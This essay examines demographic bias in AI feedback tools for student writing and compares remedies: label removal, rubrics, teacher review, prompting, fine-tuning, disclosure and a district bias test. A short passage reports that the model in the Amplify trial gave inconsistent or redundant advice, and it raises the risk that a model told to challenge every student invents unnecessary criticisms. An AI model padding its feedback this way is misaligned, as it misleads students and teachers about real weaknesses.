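No published study appears to have measured praise and criticism by student group in a feedback tool that schools actually use. Common Sense Media tested real products but did not compare their comments on essays. Tan and colleagues did make that comparison, but they sent their prompts straight to the models rather than through a product. A product adds its own hidden instructions, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of a label. Brisk also uses different models for different tasks.

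### Should feedback depend on who the student is?

The case for personalised feedback is that identical comments do not help every student equally. A student who recently immigrated may not understand "strengthen your counterargument", and a student who reads slowly may act on two comments but give up when given ten. *What Are the Risks of AI Assistants for Teachers?* (Government Technology, 2025) quotes Common Sense Media as saying that personalisation requires knowing what students have mastered and what support they need. Without that knowledge, AI materials may be too hard for some students and keep others from work at their grade level. Many educators also believe that acknowledging students' cultures and experiences makes them more engaged in school.

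Leaving out information about the student does not make the feedback neutral. The model then uses its usual style, which Tan considers rather discouraging. Tan and colleagues also cite research showing that language models favour standard academic English, which disadvantages students who write in other varieties even if nobody mentions their background.

The argument against giving the tool labels for students is that the faults it should address are in the essay. If a claim has no evidence, the writer needs to hear about it, whoever they are. A label adds only what the model associates with a group, which may not fit the individual. "The student is Hispanic" does not show whether the student speaks Spanish, let alone has trouble with English verbs.

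A small difference can also matter if it continues all year. Torney says a struggling reader who gets only simplified texts for a year will not progress towards grade-level ones. Tanya Baker, who runs the National Writing Project, had a similar worry. She told The Hechinger Report that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

Sparks adds that a teacher can ignore a Spanish-sounding name, whereas a model treats everything in the prompt as relevant. This overstates the difference, since many teachers in the experiments on human feedback did not ignore names and photographs.

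Tan and colleagues take a position between the two sides, writing that a teaching stance that varies with the student may be better than "blindness", provided it is "explicit and accountable". A school could apply this by writing down what may change the feedback, and how. One rule might be, "If a student has trouble with long instructions, make one request per comment, but always comment on the argument." Teachers and parents could challenge that rule or check whether a tool follows it. They can't do this with a model's unstated tendency to write "simpler" and "shorter" whenever a prompt mentions a disability.

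Much of the disagreement disappears if schools separate a student's needs from a student's identity. If a student's last two essays gave no evidence, that work is a good reason for the tool to focus on evidence, whereas the student's race or gender is not. Disability and English-learner labels are harder to judge, because they show that a student may need help but not what kind. A sensible default would let these labels affect how the tool phrases a criticism, but not which weaknesses it mentions. This won't settle every case, because shorter feedback has to leave something out, and someone who knows the student should choose what.

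### Leaving out labels

The simplest remedy is for teachers not to describe the student to the model. This takes no extra work, and the Stanford results support it directly. It is only a partial fix, because names, dialect and the content of an essay can still affect the model's response, and removing the name from the file deals with only the first of these.

A teacher who leaves out the labels also loses the chance to ask for comments that suit the student. If a district deletes all demographic data, it can no longer check whether some groups get worse feedback. Khan Academy avoids that problem in its tests by giving the data to analysts, who use it to look for unfairness.

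### Giving a rubric and a skill goal

A teacher can instead tell the tool what the student should learn next. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, gives it her rubric and a goal for the assignment. She told Sparks she might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should work up to four or five. She would not use motivation to judge writing skill, because a student's motivation can change with the topic.

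This gives the model information from the student's own work and replaces a vague label with a task. In Quinn's experiment on marking, rubrics nearly removed the racial gap in teachers' ratings, but the experiment didn't measure comments. No study described here has tested whether giving a model a rubric or a goal makes its comments fairer.

The goal can also introduce bias. A teacher with low expectations of one student might ask them for five sentences and an equally skilled classmate for two paragraphs. A model might also respond to "usually writes one to three sentences" as it would to "low-achieving". Using the same goal for all students at a similar level would reduce the risk from teachers' expectations and save time. Adding a goal about argument or evidence would keep the feedback from being only about length.

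### Teacher review

Tan recommends that teachers review the comments before students see them. MagicSchool's terms require teachers to check for bias and suggest treating the AI's work as a draft that is about 80% complete.

Checking AI feedback properly takes a lot of time. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, imagines a university instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words each and writes 200 words of feedback on each one, for a total of 75,000 words read and 10,000 written. If AI drafts the feedback, the instructor still has to read all 75,000 words, plus the drafts, to check it. Editing the drafts is quicker than writing the feedback, but the instructor can save far more time by not reading the essays.

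Reviewing the comments without reading the essays defeats the purpose, because a teacher may spot a rude or confusing remark but cannot notice a missing criticism. People also tend to trust automated suggestions too much, which researchers call automation bias. Common Sense Media found that many platforms make it too easy to send AI material to a class without review, and warned that new teachers may lack the experience to catch its faults.

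Teachers could read each essay first and note its most important weakness before opening the AI's comments. They would then notice if the AI had missed it, but they would lose much of the time the tool saves. Even careful review would not reveal a pattern across groups, as Torney's experience with the behaviour plans shows. Teachers who are reluctant to criticise certain students may also approve comments with the same bias.

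### Asking the model for wise feedback

A developer could add a few sentences to the prompt asking the model for wise feedback, which includes assuring students that they can meet high standards. The evidence for wise feedback is promising, but it comes from small experiments in which the messages came from people. Students may find the assurance less convincing from software that has seen one essay.

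*Asset-oriented AI feedback for Black & Latino students at scale* reports a related trial by Amplify, a curriculum company. Amplify invited 95 middle school maths teachers, and 44 took part. They wrote comments to students who had simplified 4 − 2x + 5x as 4 − 7x. A language model then suggested improvements to the comments, following a prompt that described informative feedback with high expectations. When one teacher wrote, "Not correct, give it another try," the model suggested pointing out what the student had done right and asking them to review how to combine like terms.

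Just over half of the teachers at schools with many Black or Hispanic students, or a mix of races, agreed the advice had helped them learn to give better feedback. But 27% of all the teachers noticed errors. Some said the model's advice was to add things they had already written, and one said it was first to give more detail and then to give less. Several felt that the advice always included some criticism.

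The trial did not measure whether students learned more or whether the model treated groups differently. But the complaints point to a risk in prompting a model not to withhold criticism. A model told to challenge every student may produce the right number of criticisms by inventing unnecessary ones.

### Training on expert teachers' comments

Researchers can also change the model itself. *Developing Language Models for Power-Affirming Writing Feedback*, an early Stanford project by Tan, Mah and colleagues, collected comments by 18 experienced teachers on 300 student essays. The researchers wanted models to write "power-affirming" feedback, which treats the student as an author, takes up the student's own words and pushes for deeper analysis.

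Two doctoral students with teaching experience judged 612 of the teachers' comments and 400 by ChatGPT. The team used these judgements to train a program that scores any comment from 0 to 1. The researchers concluded that changing the prompt "only goes so far". But further training Meta's Llama 2 on example comments produced scores above the previous limit for language models.

A higher score means a comment resembles those the two judges liked. It does not show that students write better essays, and the project did not test whether the comments changed with a student's race or disability. Power-affirming feedback was also uncommon among the expert teachers. A model trained on real teachers' comments and information about their students could learn the teachers' biases along with their skill. Removing the student information from the training examples would reduce the risk. The method also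 takes many hours of expert work, so developers would need to do it rather than schools.

### Disclosing what the model receives

According to Tan and colleagues, most platforms do not reveal how they prompt their models or what teaching priorities they follow. McGraw Hill reveals some of this in its *Writing Assistant Disclosure*. The label, styled like a food nutrition label, names the underlying model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) and states that the tool has no access to user data. The feedback follows the assignment's text and scoring rubric.

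The label does not include the prompt. Publishing the prompt would be easy, though companies may regard it as a trade secret. Schools could then see whether the tool adds a student's details to a request. But they can't tell from a prompt how a model will respond to it, and few people would have predicted the Stanford results from the researchers' instructions. Disclosure is therefore most useful for deciding what to test.

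### A test that a school district could run

A counterfactual test is the only one of these proposals that directly measures bias in the tool a school plans to buy. Districts have had little federal help with this. Chalkbeat noted in August 2025 that the US Education Department's recent AI guidelines did not directly address bias.

A district could take 300 essays on at least two topics from a public collection such as PERSUADE, to avoid sharing its own students' work. In the Stanford study, the main themes became stable at about 300 essays. Staff would enter six versions of each essay through an ordinary teacher account.

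| Version | What the tool is told about the student | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Baseline |
| 2 | Nothing, on a second run | Shows how much the comments vary by chance |
| 3 | "The student is in eighth grade" | Shows the effect of any description |
| 4 | "The student has a learning disability" | Compare with version 3 |
| 5 | A name associated with White students | Compare with version 6 |
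| 6 | A name associated with Black students | Compare with version 5 |

Versions 5 and 6 should use many different names, since a single name may have other associations. The district could add gender, English-learner status or anything else its teachers tend to enter.

Someone would then remove names and mentions of disability from the comments, so that readers could not tell the versions apart. The readers would count the praise, higher-order criticism and surface criticism for each essay. A second reader would recount a sample to check that the counts agree.

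Suppose, using invented figures, that essays receive an average of 0.8 fewer higher-order criticisms when the student is described as having a learning disability than they do in version 3, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 2 across the essays.

Standard error = 2 / √300 ≈ 0.12

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.12 ≈ 0.23

The true loss is then probably between about 0.6 and 1.0 criticisms per essay. With only 30 essays, the margin of error would be about 0.7, too wide for the district to tell a trivial loss from a serious one.

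The district should decide beforehand how large a gap it will accept, for example half a higher-order criticism per essay. For race, a clear gap above that limit would be reason enough to reject the tool or demand changes. For learning disability, special education teachers should also compare the two sets of comments without knowing which is which, because some of the differences may help students.

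Most of the work is reading the comments. Six versions of 300 essays produce 1,800 sets of comments, which take 90 hours to read at three minutes each. Districts could share this work by pooling the results of their bias tests, much as individual districts can already join the privacy agreements Brisk has signed for more than 20 states.

They would also need the company's permission to automate the test. MagicSchool's terms, for example, prohibit running processes while the user is logged out or placing an unreasonable load on the service. A contract could grant that permission. It could also require notice when the company changes models, because a model can change after purchase (McGraw Hill's label lists its base model as "subject to change"). A smaller repeat test after each change could then catch a large new gap.

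If the district finds a gap, it could use the same essays to test a remedy. It could add a rubric or a request for high expectations to every version, run the test again and check whether the gap shrinks without the comments getting worse for everyone.
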